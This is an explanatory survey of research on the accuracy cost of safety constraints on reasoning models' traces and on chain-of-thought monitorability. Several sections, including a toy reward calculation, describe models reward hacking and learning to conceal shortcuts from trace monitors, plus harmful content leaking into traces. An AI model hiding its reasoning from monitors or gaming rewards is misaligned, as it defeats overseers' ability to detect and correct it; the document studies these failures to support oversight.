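# The capability cost of safety constraints on a model's intermediate reasoning

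## Reasoning traces, safety constraints and how cost is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This text is the reasoning trace, or trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made this kind of model familiar.

A safety constraint on reasoning is any measure that changes, penalises, steers, cuts or hides the trace for safety reasons. Such a constraint can reduce capability, since the model does much of its problem-solving in the trace. It can also weaken oversight by a monitor, which is a model or person that reads the trace to detect unwanted behaviour. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict the model's behaviour from the trace. Training that removes unwanted content from the trace may leave the behaviour itself in place. Such a trace is called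 concealed reasoning here, though most papers call it obfuscation. Even training that scores only the final output can change the trace, an effect called feedback spillover. A developer who wants readable traces may therefore have to accept a weaker or more expensive model, and the monitorability tax is how much weaker or more expensive that model is.

### What the trace does for the model

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents reasoning as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and its context $C$ and returns a trace $T$ and an answer $A$. Users could already get a similar effect from an ordinary chat model by showing it a few worked examples or adding a line such as "Let's think step by step", but a reasoning model writes the steps without such a prompt. The two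 kinds of model differ in their training. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between them, apart from experimental reasoning models that reason in internal states instead of text.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. This makes a contest problem with twenty dependent steps hard to solve if the model has to answer immediately. With a reasoning trace, the model can write down an intermediate result, build on it, and go back when a check fails.

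Some models let the user switch the trace on or off, which allows a fairly direct test of its value. *Compare to Correct* (2026) runs two small Qwen3 models both ways on three sets of competition mathematics. Both models were more accurate with reasoning on all three sets. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tests models on writing formal specifications, which are machine-checkable statements of what a program should do. Turning reasoning on improved every model's score, by between 19% and 2,466% in relative terms. A gain of 2,466% is possible only from a starting score below 4%. The gains tended to be larger on newer problems.

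How much reasoning helps depends on the task. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) makes the same comparison on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning and by 0.2 points on reading comprehension, the latter indistinguishable from zero. If a trace contributes nothing to a task, constraining it should not reduce performance there, so a test for lost capability has to use tasks where reasoning helps, like mathematics and code.

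Output length also affects accuracy. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 1.78% of a set of contest problems when its outputs averaged about 1,020 tokens, 11.7% at about 2,000, and 24.74% at about 3,500. The two shorter averages are just below 1,024 and 2,048, which suggests that a cap cut most of those outputs off before the model had finished. A length-controlled version of the same model scored 26.52% with outputs averaging only 492 tokens, so the lower scores seem to be due more to interruption than to brevity.

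### Two ways to train a trace

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example texts. For a reasoning model, each example contains a prompt $x$, a trace $r$ and a final answer $f$. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as adjusting the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise $\log \pi_\theta(r, f \mid x)$, the log-probability the model assigns to the trace and answer together, given the prompt. A typical safety example pairs a harmful prompt with a trace that identifies the harm and an answer that refuses. People can write these examples, but usually a stronger model or the model being trained writes them.

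In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version, group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of responses to one prompt, gives each a reward $R_i$, and computes its advantage, $(R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with above-average rewards become more probable and those with below-average rewards less so, within limits on how much the model can change at once. An outcome reward gives one score to the whole response, while a process reward scores the reasoning step by step. A verifiable reward comes from a simple deterministic check, such as comparing a number with the known solution or running a program. This kind of training accounts for much of the strength of reasoning models. *Brief analysis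 of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that it raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The known weakness of this training is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

### Why developers constrain the trace

One reason to constrain a reasoning trace is that it can contain harmful detail even when the answer is safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the example of a user who asks how to get mace past airport security. The model refuses, but its trace describes ways to conceal the spray. This can also happen when the prompt isn't malicious. According to *More Sail than Ballast*, models asked about the chemical background of lewisite, a chemical weapon, discussed its synthesis in their traces without noting the risk. Anyone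 who can read the trace, or the logs that store it, can get this material even if the model refuses to answer.

How often this happens is less clear than the examples suggest. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models to score the traces and answers of 15 reasoning models on twenty safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe). A case counts as a leak if the trace reaches 4 on some principle and the answer does not, and as an escape if the answer reaches 4 and the trace does not. Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, but by at most 0.028 points. In a separate count for three small open models, on about 2,000 held-out prompts, one 7-billion-parameter model produced 354 unsafe traces and 360 unsafe answers, so its escapes slightly outnumbered its leaks. Escapes also outnumbered leaks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while leaks outnumbered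 escapes in the third. Leaks do occur, but escapes were about as common in these three models.

The other reason for a constraint is that a trace can leave the danger unmentioned. The usual illustration comes from *Beyond Safe Answers*, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts on which Sun and colleagues list the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with a Safe@1 of 94.63 and a Think@1 of 37.98. It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the answers were safe while 62% of the traces were harmful. That would be a mistake. As Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, define the metrics, the model answers each prompt $k = 5$ times, and

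$$\text{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i, \qquad \text{Think@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer is safe and $t_i$ is 1 only if the trace correctly flags all the risks that annotators recorded for the prompt. In one of their examples, a drug seller wants to know how to talk a police officer out of a traffic ticket. The trace objects to deceiving the police and overlooks the drug dealing. It contains nothing harmful, and it still fails.

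The breakdown by type of prompt shows where DeepSeek-R1 lost its points. Zheng and colleagues give the size of each group on the benchmark's website:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | DeepSeek-R1, Think@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several risks at once | 1,200 | 20.78 |
| A subtle risk | 600 | 67.47 |
| A real risk next to a harmless request that resembles one | 200 | 52.70 |

Weighting the three scores by the number of prompts gives exactly 37.98. Traces that name one risk and skip another therefore lower the total the most. The selection of prompts also widened the gap. Zheng and colleagues tested candidate prompts on five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept only the prompts on which at least three models combined a safe-looking answer with faulty reasoning about the risk. The scores don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

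Even so, if 94.63% of the answers were safe and only 37.98% of the traces were fully correct, then at least 56.65% of the responses paired a safe answer with a trace that was not fully correct. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models have memorised what risky prompts look like and refuse on that basis, which would make the refusals brittle. DeepSeek-R1 answered safely all five times on 88.85% of the prompts, noticeably below its single-answer score. Across models, more accurate traces went with safer answers.

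A developer worried about leaks wants the trace to contain less, while one worried about unrecognised risk wants the model to write more. There is no reason to expect these two demands to reduce capability by the same amount.

### Where a constraint can act

Developers can intervene at five points between training and display.

1. Example traces used in training. The developer chooses what the model imitates in supervised fine-tuning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes one such dataset, STAR-1, for which a larger model wrote traces guided by a safety policy and a judge model picked the best 1,000.
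2. The reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader can score the trace as well as the answer, as Sun and colleagues do with several separate safety scores.
3. Steering during generation, which changes the model's course while it reasons. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) does this by inserting text into the trace. Li and colleagues alter the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, by pushing them from the average for unsafe examples towards the average for safe ones.
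4. Cutting or rewriting steps. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes two blunt versions from earlier work. ZeroThink forces the model to start from an empty trace, and LessThink supplies a stock opening to the effect that the request needs little thought.
5. Filtering what is shown. The model writes its trace as before, and users see a summary, a part of it or nothing.

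Where a constraint acts largely determines what it can damage. Training on example traces or with rewards changes the model's parameters, so it can affect the response to any later prompt, even a geometry problem with no safety content. Steering and cutting act on one response at a time, so a developer can in principle reserve them for risky prompts, if those prompts can be identified. Filtering the display does not change the model's computation.

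### The safety tax and the tests behind it

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave the capability cost its usual name. Sun and colleagues later put it in a formula, which in terms of accuracy $A$ on reasoning problems reads

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\; A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}).$$

If a model's score falls from 60% to 56% after safety training, the cost is 4 points; if it rises to 63%, the cost is zero, because the formula doesn't count gains. The formula also leaves out over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Mathematics problems rarely look dangerous, so over-refusal has to be tested separately.

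Most of the accuracy figures come from four benchmarks. The accuracies listed are for unconstrained models in experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. It equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems.

| Benchmark | Content | Problems | Value of one problem | Standard error |
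|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for high-school students | 30 | 3.3 points | 8.9 points at 40.00% |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent competitive programming problems, checked by running the code | 166 (Sun and colleagues' version) | 0.6 points | 3.8 points at 39.76% |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 198 (Diamond subset) | 0.5 points | 3.5 points at 58.59% |
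| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems of mixed difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.2 points at 91.60% |

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is hard for people, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model beats the human competitors' mean score. The exam's difficulty makes it attractive as a test of reasoning, but it has only 30 problems. Huang and colleagues' model scored 40.00% on AIME 2024 before safety training and 30.00% after training on one of their two safety datasets, a drop from twelve problems solved to nine. If the two runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 12 points, which is larger than the drop. On MATH-500 the same model went from 91.60% to 87.40%. That drop is less than half as large in points, but it covers 21 problems and is more than twice its standard error, so it is much better evidence of a real loss.

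The formula makes the noise worse by counting every rise in score as zero, so rises can't cancel falls. If safety training had no effect on a model with a true AIME accuracy of 40%, chance would raise the second score about as often as it lowered it, but the average measured tax over many such experiments would still be about 5 points. A signed difference avoids this problem. Averaging several attempts at each problem also helps, although the test still covers only 30 problems.

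Comparing the two versions of a model question by question also helps. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that GPT-5 scored 98.7% with its trace and 93.5% without it on a 77-question law-school test. The 5.2-point gap comes from four questions that GPT-5 answered correctly only with the trace. If the trace made no difference, all four would favour the same version one time in eight (p = .125), so the result is weak evidence. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, the gap was smaller, at 3.4 points, but the p-value was below .001.

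### What a measured loss can be blamed on

Even if the loss is real, it may not come from constraining the trace, because most safety training changes traces and answers together. The fine-tuning objective above raises the probability of $r$ and $f$ jointly, and an outcome reward in reinforcement learning reinforces the whole response. If a model does worse at mathematics afterwards, the content of its new traces may be the cause. But the model may instead have learned to write short traces from the examples, learned to refuse, or drifted during further training on text that another model wrote.

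Some evidence supports the last of these. *ThinkSafe* trains models on safety examples that the models generate themselves, so the traces keep each model's own style. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average reasoning accuracy rose from 53.77% to 57.30%, while the average on safety tests, where lower is better, fell from 50.24% to 42.20%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same safety average fell from 19.57% to 4.50% and reasoning accuracy stayed roughly the same. These models learned from safety traces and lost little or no reasoning accuracy, which suggests that the source of the examples explains part of the losses elsewhere. However, *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that the methods it compares differ in their objectives as well as their data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the source.

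A cleaner comparison would train the same model twice on the same prompts and final answers, with traces of equal length from the same source, and vary only whether the traces meet the safety requirement. Huang and colleagues' two datasets don't allow this comparison, because one pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed trace and a flat refusal, while the other pairs them with long traces from a different model. A difference between their results could therefore come from the length, the source or the answers.

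## Theory: why a constraint could lower accuracy or conceal intent

Whether a constraint on the trace lowers accuracy or leads to concealed reasoning should depend largely on how much a model can compute between one token and the next. Removing written steps that the model needs also removes computation, which can lower accuracy, but a model that doesn't need those steps can still do the reasoning without writing it down.

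### The trace as working memory

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. The model runs through the whole stack once for each token it writes, and each run is called a forward pass. Within a pass, information only moves up, because each layer reads what the layer below computed for the current token and earlier ones. A result from the top layer can't return to the bottom for further work unless the model writes it as a token, which the next pass reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the trace as a form of working memory.

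Complexity theory makes this precise by comparing a transformer with a circuit, which is a network of simple operations wired together without loops. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output, which have to happen one after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. With $T$ written steps, transformers of this kind can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ operations can solve.

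The number of reasoning steps has to grow with the size of the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a trace adds little power if it grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove minimum trace lengths for an idealised transformer. According to similar results listed in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), multiplication, finding a median and checking whether a string has an odd number of ones all need traces that grow at least in proportion to the input. With any fixed cap on trace length, such a model must therefore fail at these tasks once the inputs are long enough.

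Those theorems are mostly about what some transformer could do. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds for every transformer, regardless of its training. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach on it. If the trace is replaced with filler text, or with anything else that doesn't depend on the trace's content, the model's accuracy can't exceed this ceiling.

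To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply up to 128 elements of the group $A_5$, which is equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations that can leave it in any of 60 orientations. Models that wrote down the running product after every element were always right. When the experimenters erased the trace, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing. Models that learned to write only every $k$-th product also did no better than guessing, which suggests that removing even some of the steps can reduce accuracy to chance when a task needs all of them.

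Results on benchmark mathematics are less extreme. On MATH-500, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. Shuffling the sentences of the trace, however, changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark. He et al. attribute this to the model only having to find the sentence that states the answer. This limits what a developer can learn from the filler result, because replacing a finished trace removes the stated answer along with the steps that led to it. A safety constraint would normally remove much less, perhaps only the sentences that discuss an exploit.

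### How much a model can compute without writing

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the limit for specific models. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. For a network that computes a function $f$, they define

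$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \in C}\; \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The minimum is there because a long computation that someone could rearrange into a short one shouldn't count as deep. A model's opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between readable points.

Finding the true minimum is likely to be intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues get an upper bound by measuring one circuit that computes the function. Adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds of pairwise addition. For a toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 operations, so the bound is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound runs from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion). The largest model's bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$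 for $T$ tokens, so doubling the text it reads adds only 20 operations, whereas writing one more token allows up to another 11,662.

The calculation requires all numbers to have the same fixed precision and the circuit's size to grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without the size limit, an enormous lookup table would give any function a shallow circuit. The calculation also treats tokens as readable, which is a judgement rather than a theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base this judgement on the fact that models learn to imitate human text, and they warn that heavy reinforcement learning could weaken it.

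The bound depends strongly on the architecture. With $L$ layers, $T$ tokens, of which $T_{\text{cot}}$ are in the trace, and internal states of size $D$, it grows as follows:

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Reasoning in internal states instead of text | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
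| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

None of this proves that a particular task needs a reasoning trace. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems, including one form of planning. But Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

A safety constraint doesn't normally change a model's opaque serial depth. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define a stricter version of the measure that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves unchanged, even when the training scores the trace itself. A penalty therefore can't raise the limit on a transformer's silent computation, though the model may learn to make better use of what the limit allows. They find no open-source reasoning model with a depth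 above 17,000. The measure doesn't guarantee a readable trace, because by design it still counts tokens as readable after training has garbled them.

New architectures could loosen the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reuses some of its layers in a loop. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression is that the model solves hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

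### Reasoning a model must write and reasoning it tends to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity, when a task takes more serial computation than the model can do silently, so it has to write something down. The second is propensity, when the model could manage without writing but tends to write anyway. They quote traces that contain phrases like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Deciding to exploit a flaw probably takes very little computation, so the model likely writes such phrases out of habit. Working out how to exploit a flaw in a large program may well require a trace.

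A penalty on the trace should affect necessary and habitual reasoning differently. A model that habitually states its intentions can stop without losing accuracy. If the penalised step is necessary, the model has to give up some accuracy, keep writing the step and accept the penalty, or find another way to write it. The safety tax should therefore come mainly from penalising necessary reasoning, and concealment mainly from penalising habitual reasoning. A low safety tax could mean that the constraint improved the model's behaviour with little loss of accuracy, or that it removed only sentences the model didn't need.

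### A toy example

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning can earn an average reward of 0.4 by doing a task honestly, or 1.0 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The developer adds a monitor and subtracts 0.8 from the reward whenever it flags the model's reasoning trace. The monitor flags 90% of traces where the model exploits the flaw and says so, 10% of traces where it exploits the flaw without saying so, and no honest traces.

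| Behaviour | Task reward | Expected penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, stated | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Shortcut, unstated | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Without the penalty, both versions of the shortcut earn 1.0, so the model has no incentive to hide it. With the penalty, honest work earns more than the stated shortcut, as the developer intended, but the unstated shortcut earns more than either. The unstated shortcut earns $1 - 0.1\lambda$ under a penalty of $\lambda$, so honest work earns more than it only when $\lambda$ exceeds 6. If the monitor also flagged 10% of honest traces, no penalty would be large enough to make honest work earn more.

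Now suppose that the shortcut requires substantial reasoning, and succeeds only 20% of the time when the model leaves that reasoning out of the trace. Its expected reward is then $0.2 - 0.08 = 0.12$, which is less than the reward for honest work. The break-even success rate is 48%. Below that rate, the model's need to reason in the trace protects the developer, because hiding the shortcut is less rewarding than working honestly.

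The same arithmetic can produce a loss of accuracy. Suppose the honest solution includes a step that the monitor wrongly flags as misconduct half the time, and omitting the step halves the task reward. Keeping the step earns $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$ and omitting it earns 0.2, so training favours the worse solution.

Reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that the model tries, so expected rewards alone don't determine what it learns. Under group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, honest work scores above average in a group where all the shortcuts are stated. In a group with one response of each kind, including an unstated shortcut, the average is 0.53 at the expected rewards above, and honest work scores below it. A model that rarely tries the unstated shortcut might settle into honest work first. OpenAI reported in 2025 that training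 against a monitor can produce concealed reasoning, a result that *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* takes as its starting point.

### When a necessary trace still leaves something out

The toy example treats a shortcut as either stated or unstated, but what a monitor looks for may be one influence among many. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with medical diagnosis. The model received a patient's record and had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The experimenters removed one fact from the record and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. If the success rate was $p_1$ with the fact and $p_0$ without it, they estimate that the fact influenced at least

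$$R = \frac{\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers. For example, a rise from 40% to 50% would give $R = 20\%$.

The experimenters kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the answer without a trace. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a clinical detail called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either as a reason. When the experimenters added the fact only after the model had reached an answer, the effect was about 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the clinical detail. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning without being stated as a reason.

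Bürger and colleagues conclude that "necessary" covers several different situations, and they arrange them in levels:

- **Level 0:** the model may not need the trace at all.
- **Level 1:** the model needs the trace to reach the answer.
- **Level 2:** the model also needs the trace to process the particular influence that the monitor is looking for.
- **Level 3:** processing that influence takes a run of consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it.

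The two thyroid results reach at least Level 2. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable at Level 3 if the run is long enough and training doesn't put direct pressure on the trace, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments use harmless influences and models of at most 31 billion parameters. An unwanted motive could plausibly work as the patient's sex does, by biasing many ordinary steps without needing a step of its own. In that case, the difficulty of the task would offer little protection. A detailed plan to avoid detection is a better candidate for Level 3. This fits OpenAI's suggestion, from its tests of Astra, that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

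### A fragile opportunity

The position paper by Korbak and colleagues has 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It calls readable traces an opportunity because an outcome reward doesn't score the trace directly, so the trace can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. Ordinary prompted reasoning lacks this advantage because training pushes it to look helpful and harmless, like any other output.

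The opportunity is fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways to lose it. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could make traces drift away from ordinary language, since the reward doesn't depend on whether humans can understand them. Training directly on the trace, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, could make it a less faithful account of how the model decides. Training on the answer can also affect the trace through feedback spillover, because the same parameters produce both. A model that reasons in internal states might not need to write its thoughts down.

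The paper recommends that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train or deploy. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. If that version were less capable, the lost capability would be an example of the monitorability tax. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) made similar recommendations on behalf of the industry.

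Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, "though far from clear", that supervising the reasoning could substantially improve a model's alignment, and they would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic gain in alignment. They make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users, since visible traces create pressure to make them look safe. They also want monitoring to supplement other safety methods, because a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down.

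### Correct answers with invalid traces

The accuracy argument and the case for monitoring are both simplest if the written steps produce the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker condition, whether the steps form a valid derivation. It used iGSM, a set of synthetic school-mathematics problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. The models had 124 million parameters and were trained only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations parsed and had correct arithmetic but did not match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong inputs.

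This training didn't reward concealment, so an invalid trace isn't evidence of it. The check is also strict. Arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so different quantities often have the same value, and a step that uses the wrong quantity can still give the right number.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained other models on damaged traces. In some, the opening sentences became a block of the same tokens in random order, with the rest intact. In others, the whole trace came from a different problem. Accuracy, in percent, was:

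| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. These results weaken the claim that every written step contributes to the answer, since scrambling the opening of the trace barely lowered accuracy. They support the claim that longer problems need a trace with relevant content, because traces from other problems were no better than no trace. The 30% row is the most worrying for monitoring. No trace from that model passed the check, yet its accuracy at 15 operations was three times that of the model without a trace. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the scrambled text, which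 still contained the right names and values, and how much came from the intact steps that followed. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such small models to leading systems.

### Why theory can't give the size of either effect

Predicting the safety tax requires knowing how much of a model's accuracy depends on the steps that a constraint removes. For concealment, we would need to know how often unwanted behaviour succeeds without those steps, and how likely training is to find a way to carry it out without writing them. The depth bounds give none of these numbers. Gemma's 11,662 operations include every round of addition inside a matrix multiplication, and no one has a way to convert them into steps of reasoning.

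He and colleagues found that a model can fall far short of what its architecture allows. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B scored at most 3% on sequences of just four rotations. A two-layer transformer, trained on the task with the correct running product supplied at every position, could follow about eight rotations in a single pass, and an eight-layer one about 110. How much a model can compute without a trace therefore depends heavily on its training, and we can't predict from the theorems or the toy example how much of that ability a penalty on the trace would bring out in a large model.

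## Fine-tuning experiments on safe reasoning traces

Researchers can't derive the size of the safety tax from theory, so they have to measure it. Most have used supervised fine-tuning, partly because it takes little compute. In Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* study, each training run on the main model took less than 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

That model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained it separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests and safe responses, for five epochs. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every request has the same trace, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other dataset was a sample of SafeChain, an existing dataset whose traces run to several paragraphs and vary with the request. For a user who wants classified details of FBI investigations, the trace covers the user's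 possible motives, the law and the potential harm, followed by a plan for a polite refusal.

Fine-tuning on either dataset made s1.1-32B safer but less accurate. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500 fell from 63.40% to 56.31% with SafeChain and to 32.49% with DirectRefusal. On 1,000 harmful test requests, its share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added. Qwen-32B-instruct, the ordinary chat model that s1.1-32B started from, averages 40.76% and beats the DirectRefusal model on all three benchmarks.

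Huang and colleagues then tested two more reasoning models of the same size, this time on GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8.1 points and didn't make the model safer, as its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, however, lost only 1.0 point with SafeChain.

### SafeChain's own results

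*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss of capability with its full dataset. The researchers started with 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, some in plain language and some disguised. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered each prompt five times. The researchers kept a prompt only if the safety classifier Llama-Guard rated all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, including 22,112 harmless requests.

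They trained two smaller models from the same DeepSeek family, R1-7B and R1-8B. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that doesn't write a trace. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | R1-7B before | SafeChain | GPT-3.5 answers | R1-8B before | SafeChain | GPT-3.5 answers |
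|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| HumanEval (short coding tasks) | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
| MBPP (short coding tasks) | 38.9 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
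| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests) | 49.6 | 61.2 | 96.8 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 97.2 |

The LiveCodeBench row is the most informative. Fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 answers made both models much safer but lowered their scores by 24.8 and 23.0 points, while fine-tuning on SafeChain did not lower their scores. SafeChain improved safety much less, leaving more than a third of the responses to harmful requests unsafe. The GPT-3.5 data differs from SafeChain both in its source and in having no traces, so the comparison doesn't show which difference lowered the scores.

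Some of the other numbers look wrong. R1-7B's HumanEval score rose by 24 points after fine-tuning on SafeChain, and by almost as much with the GPT-3.5 data that sharply lowered its LiveCodeBench score. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) suspect the testing software for HumanEval and MBPP, which started every response with a sentence announcing a finished Python script. That would have made the original reasoning models skip their traces and score too low. Two other measurements of the original R1-7B on HumanEval fit this explanation: 73.8% in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) and 77.4% in *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

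R1-8B's improvement on AIME, from five problems solved to thirteen, is also hard to attribute to safety data. Without AIME and the two suspect coding tests, the average change is −0.3 points for R1-7B and −1.1 for R1-8B. These averages still support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that SafeChain roughly preserves these models' accuracy.

### Why the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting Jiang and colleagues', but the two teams ran different experiments. The amount of data doesn't explain why Huang and colleagues found a larger loss in capability, because they trained on only 5,000 examples for five epochs, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained each model on 80,000 for two. Huang and colleagues' learning rate, which scales how much each training step changes the model's parameters, was five times as high, at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They also picked only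 harmful requests from SafeChain, so their training data included no requests that the model should answer in full.

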